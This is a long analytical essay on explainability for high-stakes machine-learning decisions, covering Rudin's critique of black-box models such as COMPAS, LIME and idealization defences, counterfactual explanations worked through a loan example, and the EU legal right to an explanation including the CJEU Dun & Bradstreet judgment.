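Even an accurate explanation can leave out so much that it is of little use. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other marking the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. In Miller's terms, they can't explain why the network chose the husky rather than the flute. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't compare it with the maps for other labels. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

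Another objection is that people often need to combine a model's output with facts not included in the model. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Rudin and colleagues add the example of a defendant who has joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who doesn't know how much the score depends on age or past arrests will struggle to decide how much the programme should lower the score. She may ignore the score or simply let it determine her decision, even though it is supposed to be advisory.

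Rudin's alternative is a short points system, such as one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds others for prior arrests. A total of 1 point means a risk of 50.0%, and 2 points mean 73.1%. A judge who thinks the treatment programme should count for as much as being 40 or over can subtract a point, which lowers a risk of 73.1% to 50.0%. Her adjustment is still a guess, but other people can see and dispute it. A list of inputs would be a simpler remedy for part of the problem, even with a complicated model, because the judge would then know that the model ignores the seriousness of the crime.

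Rudin also worries about mistakes in the data. COMPAS involves more than 130 factors, and she calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 130 entries, the figure would be 73%, because the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹³⁰, or 27%.

However, most of the entries don't affect the risk scores. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the items. Both numbers could be right, because the formula first combines groups of answers into a few scales. Assuming that 1% of entries are wrong, about 23% of forms would contain a relevant error if 26 entries matter, and about 6% would if only six do. Some of those errors would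 be too small to change a decision. Still, two defendants with the same history could get different scores because of a typing mistake, and neither could check the calculation because it is secret.

### Why firms prefer black boxes

Rudin thinks black boxes persist mainly because companies profit from them. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could do the calculation themselves. She reports that a list of three short rules predicts rearrest about as well as the proprietary COMPAS model, but sees no obvious way to profit from it.

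She also describes a conflict of responsibility. If a mistake in a complicated score keeps someone in prison for extra years, the company that designed the score loses nothing. She compares this with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In another example, Google showed air quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter during the 2018 California wildfires. BreezoMeter's secret model rated the air as good when people were finding their cars covered in ash, although a free government index would have given a reliable answer.

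Some defenders of secrecy argue that people would game a model if they knew how it worked. Rudin replies that a model people can game is usually badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can only improve their score by becoming more creditworthy. This reply is stronger for real changes in behaviour than for lying. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and a defendant who knew how the answer affected the score could lie to lower it.

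Another defence of black boxes is that they find hidden patterns in data. Rudin answers that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. She accepts that building an interpretable model usually takes more computation and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. For high-stakes decisions, she thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

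Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations would let companies keep their models secret while treating people fairly. A lender might tell an applicant to reduce her debt when getting a better-paid job would be easier for her. To choose the most useful counterfactual, the lender would have to know how hard each change would be for her, and she may not know that herself until she tries.

### What Rudin would require

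Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling the black box anyway might count as false advertising. To replace the profits from secrecy, a funder could pay the developers a lump sum and release the model to the public. She expects the rule to end commercial models that predict reoffending, and possibly credit scoring models. She also warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning might do some good.

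A regulator would have to decide what "equally well" means. If two models are each right about 65% of the time on 1,000 test cases, chance alone gives each figure a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Rudin would make the seller responsible for looking for the interpretable alternative, though the seller has an incentive not to find one.

The rule targets both kinds of black box, so a company whose model is simple but secret could comply by publishing it. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was already trying in 2020 to make its model public under a patent. COMPAS remains in use, and in 2026 *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reported on its performance at a jail in New Mexico.

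Rudin's weaker proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes provided they reported how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. Buyers could then judge whether any gain in accuracy was worth the loss of transparency, and developers would have to at least try the alternative. But a developer could make a half-hearted attempt and report the poor result. Rudin complains that machine-learning researchers already do this when they compare a new method with older ones. She hopes that fear of criticism would keep developers honest, but critics could expose a weak attempt only if they had the data to build a better model.

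## The case for approximate explanations of black boxes

Rudin would replace a black box wherever a readable model performs as well. Defenders of post hoc methods think people can keep the black box and still learn why it made a decision, if they accept an approximate explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made this case in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs.

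### Why explain a model from the outside

Ribeiro and colleagues start from the problem that test scores can favor the worse of two classifiers. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and correctly labeled 94% of the posts kept out of training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

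A readable model would also have exposed the problem. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that many of the most accurate models aren't readable, and that a points system with five to ten features can't usefully classify text. Explaining a model from outside doesn't reduce its accuracy, whereas replacing it with a readable one might, though Rudin disputes how often. Developers can also use an outside method to compare different kinds of models, including kinds not yet invented.

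Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They ask instead for *local fidelity*, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

### How LIME works

To explain one output, LIME goes through five steps:

1. *Redescribe the case.* LIME breaks the case into components that a person would recognise, such as the words in a post or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
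2. *Perturb it.* It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of components removed. In a photograph, it turns the removed patches grey.
3. *Query the model.* It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. *Weight by closeness.* Copies that resemble the original count for more.
5. *Fit a sparse linear model.* It chooses a few components and gives each a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the recorded outputs.

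The weights are the explanation. In the paper's medical example, "sneeze" and "headache" have positive weights for a diagnosis of flu, and "no fatigue" has a negative one.

Formally, the explanation ξ(x) of a case x is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, G is the set of permitted explanations (linear models, in this version) and g is one of them. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which is zero if g uses at most K components and infinite if it uses more. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

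L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy has two descriptions. The black box takes z as its input, while z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which components remain. The closeness weight is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how fast the weight falls. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. Searching every set of K components would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a standard shortcut for picking a few useful features, and then fits their weights.

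Ribeiro and colleagues mention two weaknesses. First, the components may be unable to express what the model relies on. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. Second, the black box may be so irregular near the case being explained that no linear model approximates it well. They suggest measuring how well g matches f on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

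### The husky experiment

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

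Because the researchers knew what was wrong with the classifier, they could check that the explanations led people to the real fault. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look. The fault was also unusually easy to see once the right patches were visible.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly in a separate test. They used classifiers that relied on at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered, and found that LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is reassuring about simple models, but people can read those without LIME.

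In another experiment, lay people used explanations to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers and usually picked the better one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating this kind of success as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the highlights looked sensible, although none of the highlighted text had affected the model.

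### A linear explanation of the loan refusal

Suppose the auditor wants to explain why the lender refused the applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments. She submits all nine combinations of an income of 2, 3 or 4 with one, two or three missed payments. The lender approves only one of them, an income of 4 with one missed payment. The auditor records approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and fits a linear model. To keep the arithmetic simple, she uses the figures themselves and weights all nine cases equally, whereas LIME would sample at random and favour the nearer cases. The best fit is

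g = 1/9 + (income − 3)/6 − (missed payments − 2)/6

which gives these values:

| | Income 2 | Income 3 | Income 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.44 (lender approves) |
| Two missed payments | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Three missed payments | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.11 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the fit predicts refusal in every case. Its fidelity is 8 out of 9, or 89%, and it misses the only approval. The statement "the lender refuses everyone" would also score 89%.

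The slopes are more informative than the predictions. Both have the correct sign, since a higher income helps and missed payments hurt. The figure of 1/6 is exactly the share of one-step income increases that turn a refusal into an approval, because the nine cases allow six such increases and one of them changes the decision. The same is true of removing one missed payment.

A critic would reply that neither step alone would have helped this applicant. She needed both, and a linear model can't represent that because it adds up the effect of each feature separately. Rudin would call 1/6 a trend in the lender's decisions rather than the reason for this one. A defender would say that the applicant has learned which two facts counted and in which direction. If the form had also asked for a postcode that the lender ignored, the postcode's slope would have been zero. The auditor can also report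 that the fit is rough, accounting for only 37.5% of the variation in the nine decisions.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation, which has at least two sources in the loan example. The first is random sampling. If the auditor drew ten cases at random from the nine, with repeats allowed, she would have a 31% chance of missing the approval, and both slopes would then be zero. Drawing thousands of cases solves that problem, but the slopes still depend on the second source, the choice of neighbourhood. If she gives more weight to nearer cases, the slopes shrink, because the approved case differs from the applicant's in both features. If she extends the grid to incomes of 1 to 5 and zero to four missed payments, the slopes are 0.12 and fidelity rises to 96%, but the fit still wrongly predicts refusal for an income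 of 4 with one missed payment.

### Explanations as idealizations

Philosophers who defend approximate explanations point out that scientists routinely use false models. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that molecules don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an *idealization*.

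Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this to answer what he calls the rationalization objection, which he attributes to Rudin and to Babic and colleagues, who wrote that post hoc explanations give only "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs it as follows:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
2. It matches the black box's outputs imperfectly.
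3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises but rejects the third, because it would discredit much of science. For example, vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that haven't. Biologists use a model with an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain how this behavior could evolve. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

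He lists three signs that a distortion is a useful idealization rather than a mistake, and finds them all in LIME:

- *Simplification.* A person can take in a short list of weights, but not a network with billions of them.
- *Flagging.* Giving something a value of zero marks it as unimportant. The gas law does this with the forces between molecules, and LIME does it with the patches it turns grey.
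- *Focus.* Leaving out some real influences makes the pattern of interest easier to see. LIME leaves out whatever matters only far from the case, as the auditor's nine cases leave out the rule that approves anyone with an income of at least 8.

The comparison is weakest on flagging. Fleisher says flagging works because any competent user can see that the zero is not literally true. A physicist knows that molecules interact, but someone who sees a zero beside "postcode" can't tell whether the lender ignores postcodes, gives them a little weight or relies on them in a way the method missed.

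Focus also has a problem. Fleisher thinks small changes are more useful to an applicant than large ones, but this applicant can't undo a missed payment, so the distant rule about an income of 8 may be the only one that can help her.

Fleisher doesn't treat the three signs as proof that an explanation is good, because it also has to predict well, as a scientific model does. He concedes that current methods often disagree about which features mattered, that people can manipulate some of these methods, and that successful uses may be rare. In a later talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), he called disagreement between methods one of their biggest problems. He concludes that a post hoc explanation can in principle provide real understanding. That answers Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong", but not her advice to judges and lenders, who have to decide whether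 to rely on the methods they have now.

### Understanding without strict truth

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar view for different reasons. Philosophers traditionally required every statement in an explanation to be true. Páez thinks that nobody can meet that condition for a deep neural network, and that researchers should therefore aim for understanding, which doesn't require every statement to be true. A subway map, for example, misstates the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it helps passengers because it gets the lines, stations and interchanges right.

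Some falsehoods prevent understanding. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man doesn't understand why his house burned down because he blames vandals when the cause was faulty wiring. But Páez thinks an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, can still understand why a bridge collapsed. The difference seems to be that only the engineer has the right cause. By that standard, the auditor's fit is somewhere in between, because it includes the right features but misrepresents how they combine.

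Páez would not defend LIME on these grounds, because he thinks it offers only a functional understanding, a grasp of how outputs vary with inputs. He thinks settling for that means trusting the black box like an oracle. Someone with only functional knowledge can't tell whether a pattern will hold when conditions change. He prefers proxy models, such as decision trees, that approximate how the black box works over some range of cases. However, researchers usually fit those trees to the black box's outputs too, so it isn't clear that they reveal more about its mechanism than LIME does.

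A defence of approximate explanations based on understanding also requires some agreement about what understanding is. Speith and colleagues (2024) call the lack of clarity about what it means to understand an AI system a roadblock to progress in the field.

### What makes an idealization legitimate

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) accepts that an explanation can contain falsehoods and still be good, but argues that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME aim at good idealizations, not that they succeed. Her example of a bad idealization comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the Dutch health institute later removed the limit.

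On the theory of idealization that Sullivan uses, the gas law is legitimate because it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. She would therefore ask what an explanation is for, whether its distortions suit that purpose, whether it passes a test showing that they are harmless, and whether its users know about them. She offers three possible rules for the test, which we can apply to the auditor's fit:

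| Rule | What it requires | The auditor's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation model gives the same output as the black box for every input | Fails, because it refuses an income of 4 with one missed payment |
| Elimination | Removing the features it treats as irrelevant doesn't change the decision | Passes, because it treats neither feature as irrelevant |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold | Passes the map version on these nine cases if the threshold is 80%, but not if it is 95% |

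An explanation that lists every feature always passes the elimination rule, so the theory also requires the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The lender refuses anyone with an income of 3 whatever their payment record. Income alone therefore guarantees this refusal, but the fit gives missed payments equal weight. However, an applicant who hopes to be approved at an income of 4 needs to know about missed payments, which is why the explanation's purpose has to be decided first.

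Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, another method that scores features, probably distort more than they should. She cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but Jacovi and Goldberg had described something close. In their test, researchers erase the words an explanation ranks lowest and check that the decision stays the same.

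She considers using several methods together as a remedy, just as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. This might help an auditor, but someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and an applicant who saw them all could just end up confused.

### Grading faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging an explanation method as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so they expect that some input will always expose a mismatch between the two. Researchers who look for counterexamples will keep finding them but learn little about whether the method is good enough to use.

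They would rather grade faithfulness, and suggest two ways to do it. Researchers could grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might work for film reviews but not for answering questions. Or they could grade it by region of the input space, so users could rely on it for some cases even if it fails for others. The auditor might report that, for applicants similar to this one, her fit reliably predicts refusals but not approvals.

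That is more useful than a single 89% figure, but it still measures fidelity rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to the field to define a graded measure of faithfulness. They seem too pessimistic about narrow claims, since a single counterfactual can be incomplete without being false.

Their standard also applies to Rudin's side. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers have to verify. Some researchers had made that claim about attention, a mechanism that lets a language-processing network give some words more weight than others, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights explain the network's decisions.

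### Whether users know where explanations fail

Defenders and critics agree that the limits of an approximate explanation must be made clear. Páez requires a proxy model to be "absolutely transparent about [its] limitations", much as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter did, and Sullivan notes that the gas law succeeds partly because physicists know where it breaks down. Many people who receive explanations of AI decisions, however, know little about machine learning.

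Fleisher states that LIME reports to its users when it can't find a reasonably faithful model. The original paper says only that one can estimate and present a model's faithfulness. None of its experiments tested whether people would take notice of it. Even technically trained users may not be in the physicist's position, since many respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey didn't know how to check an explanation.

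A numerical score might not be enough, because an applicant told that the fit accounts for 37.5% of the variation in nearby decisions probably wouldn't guess what it left out. She would need a plain sentence, such as "These are average effects, and neither a slightly higher income nor one fewer missed payment would have been enough alone." To write that sentence, the auditor has to examine the nine decisions themselves as well as the linear fit.

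## Explanations for contesting a decision, and what the law requires

The applicant may just want to know whether the lender made a mistake about her, or what would get her approved next time, rather than how closely the auditor's fit matches the lender's rule. On this view, an explanation is whatever lets the person affected by a decision understand, contest or change it. The view developed during a dispute over whether European law already gave people a right to an explanation.

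### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Three parts of it bear on automated decisions:

- *Article 22* restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make them if, for example, the person consents, but she can then ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.
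- *Articles 13 to 15* entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".
- *Recital 71* mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision". Recitals are the preamble to an EU law. They give its reasons but aren't binding.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said that the General Data Protection Regulation would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They relied mainly on the words "meaningful information" in the regulation. They argued that an adequate explanation would at least show how the features relate to the predictions, so that an applicant could find out which features matter most or whether belonging to a minority affects her chances. They doubted that anyone could explain a neural network with many layers in this way.

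Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the opposing case in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. The lender does the first if it tells every applicant that it considers income and missed payments, and the second if it tells this applicant why it refused her. Wachter and her colleagues thought Articles 13 to 15 required only the first, which they called a "right to be informed". A right to the second appeared only in the non-binding recital, and legislators seemed to have left it out of the binding text on purpose, since an earlier draft had included it. The three researchers didn't welcome this gap and proposed changes to the law.

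In *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles replied to both papers by going back to Articles 13 to 15. "This is a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not," they wrote. They thought courts should interpret this right by its function, so that people get at least enough information to exercise their other rights.

If people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it properly, a right to contest is worth little without a right to the reasons. Two of the sceptics, Wachter and Mittelstadt, returned to this point with Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They agreed that reasons would help, but found nothing in the regulation that made reasons a precondition for contesting a decision.

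### How to compute a counterfactual explanation

Whatever the law required, Wachter and colleagues thought companies should explain all automated decisions, including favourable ones. The explanation should help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result. They argued that counterfactual explanations could serve all three purposes.

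Training adjusts a model's weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f is the model, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the penalty for missing y′. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′.

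The refused applicant has an income of 3 and two missed payments, written (3, 2). Approval is 1, refusal is 0, and the distance is the sum of the changes in the two features. Leaving her data unchanged gives a loss of λ × (0 − 1)² + 0, which is λ. Changing them to (4, 1) gives a loss of 0 + 2, because the lender would approve and each feature changes by 1. When λ is 1, leaving the data unchanged gives the lower loss. Once λ passes 2, (4, 1) does, and no other approved case is as close. The explanation is then "With an income of 4 and one missed payment, you would have been approved."

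The lender can run this search on its own computers and send the applicant only the resulting sentence, without disclosing its formula, its weights or anyone else's data. The sentence is still about the lender's own model, but it describes only how the output depends on facts about the applicant and leaves out how the model computes that output.

Counterfactuals can still reveal a simple model. If the lender also told the applicant that an income of 8 would have been enough with two missed payments, she would have seen every threshold in its secret rule, although she couldn't be sure there were no others. Two counterfactuals from a network with millions of weights would reveal much less.

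### The choice of distance

The nearest counterfactual depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

where k runs over the features. MAD_k is the *median absolute deviation*, a measure of how much feature k varies. To compute it, we find the median value of the feature, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes changes cheaper in features that vary a lot. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

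The table compares the applicant's two obvious counterfactuals. The last two rows use invented figures for how much each feature varies among the lender's applicants.

| Measure of distance | To (4, 1) | To (8, 2) | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 2 | 5 | (4, 1) |
| Number of features changed | 2 | 1 | (8, 2) |
| Weighted sum, if the MAD is 2 for income and 1 for missed payments | 1.5 | 2.5 | (4, 1) |
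| Weighted sum, if the MAD is 5 for income and 1 for missed payments | 1.2 | 1 | (8, 2) |

In the last two rows, the lender's rule and the applicant are the same, and she gets a different explanation only because other people's incomes vary more. The formula also breaks down if more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero and the lender would be dividing by it. Someone would then have to decide how much a missed payment should count.

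None of these measures takes into account that the applicant can't undo a missed payment. For her, (8, 2) is easier to reach, even though it means earning another 50,000. Wachter and colleagues accept that the nearest counterfactual may not be the most helpful, and that it matters which features a person can change. They leave the choice of distance measure to later work and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

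Their own experiment shows how much the choice matters. They trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, they got these answers:

| | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
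| Actual record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Counterfactual using the sum of squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Counterfactual using squared changes scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Counterfactual using the sum of changes divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first counterfactual requires an impossible grade average. Grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades adds little to the unscaled distance.

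For both black students in the example, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race made no difference, just as (8, 2) doesn't show that the lender ignores missed payments. Wachter and colleagues prefer large statistical studies for finding systematic bias.

### Contesting a decision and changing it

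The three purposes can require different counterfactuals. Suppose the lender's records are wrong, and the applicant has an income of 4 and one missed payment. If the lender gives her only (8, 2), she may notice the error in her income but think it isn't worth correcting, since 4 is still far below 8. She would have no reason to check the missed payments. If the lender gives her (4, 1), she can see that her true record qualifies, but (4, 1) would be useless as advice if the lender's records were right.

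A feature that nobody can change may still belong in an explanation, because the record of it can be wrong. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data but doesn't require companies to tell them which data affected the decision. Someone might have to check thousands of entries without knowing which to look at first.

The method treats features as independent of one another. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification for finding mistakes, since an error in one entry needn't affect the others. It is less suitable for giving advice, because a person who changes one thing about her life often changes others.

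### Hidden assumptions

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan developed this criticism in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argued that such explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told to raise her income by 10,000 still has to find a way to do it, such as asking for more hours or changing jobs. If she changes jobs, a lender that also considers time in employment might refuse her again.

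Another assumption is that the distribution of the data shows how to compare changes in different features. In the loan example, the spread of other people's incomes is a poor guide to how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more. They also criticise the assumption that features matter only to the decision at hand, since a change that helps someone get a loan could make another part of their life worse.

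A counterfactual is also reliable advice only if the model doesn't change. If the lender raises its threshold to 5 while the applicant is working towards an income of 4, reaching 4 will no longer get her the loan. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this and suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. That would be a good remedy, but it would give lenders a reason to offer only very cautious counterfactuals.

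### Computational hardness

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, reviewed existing proofs of how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. The problem is hard for models that combine several others and for most single models. The main exceptions are decision trees, similar diagrams, and models in which raising a feature always pushes the output in the same direction. "Hard" usually means NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, and most computer scientists think none exists.

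Artelt and colleagues prove that for some models, under certain assumptions, it is hard to find even a counterfactual that is close to the nearest, such as one at most twice as far away. The usual methods find a change that works but don't guarantee that it is the smallest.

A counterfactual can be true even if a smaller change would also have worked, so these results don't make it false. The difficulty of the search also matters less when the explanation is short. A lender with 130 yes-or-no inputs can test every change to one or two of them in 8,515 attempts. There are over 260 trillion ways to change ten, but an applicant would have little use for a counterfactual with that many changes. The results do give Rudin some support, because decision trees are among the few models for which a lender can efficiently find the nearest counterfactual, and she favors short ones.

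### Challenging an approximation

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable if the person affected can examine its reasoning, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. Leonelli objects that someone who challenges an explanation from LIME or SHAP is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model. In the auditor's linear fit, for example, each missed payment lowers the score by 1/6. If the applicant complained that 1/6 was too harsh, the lender could truthfully reply that its model doesn't use that number.

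The lender couldn't give this reply to a counterfactual, because a counterfactual describes the output of the lender's own model. But it only partly meets Leonelli's definition. The applicant can use it to dispute the facts about her, but not to examine why the lender sets the cutoff at one missed payment or whether that cutoff is reasonable. Wachter and colleagues accept that knowing the model's logic may be desirable in its own right, but they don't think people need it to contest a decision based on wrong or incomplete data.

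Leonelli wants the reasoning written down before the system makes any decisions. Experts would specify a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. A language model would read a claimant's documents and the network would do the reasoning, so that a claimant who was refused a benefit could challenge a particular link in the diagram. The proposal resembles Rudin's, except that it keeps a language model to read the documents. Leonelli admits nobody has yet found a reliable way to translate the language model's reading into the network's variables.

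Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, raise an objection that applies to any right of this kind. They argue that individual rights in privacy law have put an unreasonable burden on the average person, who has to ask for the information, understand it and act on it. A case from Austria shows how heavy that burden can be.

### What the EU's highest court decided

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The firm refused to disclose more than it already had, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second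 Austrian court then referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means.

The firm had told CK that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score indicating very good credit standing, although the actual assessment was that she couldn't pay €10 a month. If the Austrian court was right about this, the explanation CK received didn't match the decision.

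The CJEU gave its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the first ruling. It held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated decision-making works and its result in their case. The judges reasoned from the right to contest, since people can't use that right fully if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. They set several requirements:

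- The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.
- She must be able to understand which of her data the company used.
- A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria can't exclude trade secrets as a general rule.

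The judges added that the Austrian court could decide that it was enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), had already widened the range of cases the right covers. The CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a clerk approve decisions that follow the score.

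### Which positions the judgment favours

The CJEU's judgment is closest to Selbst and Powles's position. The court found the right in the phrase they had pointed to and, as they had proposed, interpreted it by what it enables people to do. Goodman and Flaxman correctly said that the right exists, but said much less about why. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were wrong about how the court would read Article 15, since the judges used the non-binding recital to interpret the binding text. But the court agreed with them that companies needn't always disclose the full algorithm.

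The remark about changes in CK's data is encouraging for supporters of counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't mean that every counterfactual is sufficient. If the lender told the refused applicant only that an income of 8 would have been enough, she wouldn't learn that it had also used her missed payments. The counterfactual (4, 1) mentions both income and missed payments, so it fits the judgment better. The judgment doesn't require the nearest counterfactual, so the hardness results don't prevent lenders from complying.

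The words "actually applied" count against surrogates, because the auditor's linear fit describes a principle that the lender never applied. The lender would probably need to check the fit against the rule and explain where the fit is wrong. The CJEU did not adopt Rudin's remedy, since a company may still use a black box if it can explain the result. But because the company can't use complexity as an excuse, it has a good reason to choose a model it understands.

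Of the three purposes, the judgment gives the most weight to understanding and challenging the decision. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person do both. Neither the judgment nor the press release requires a company to advise people on how to get a better result next time.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on output from systems that the Act lists as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety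 or fundamental rights.

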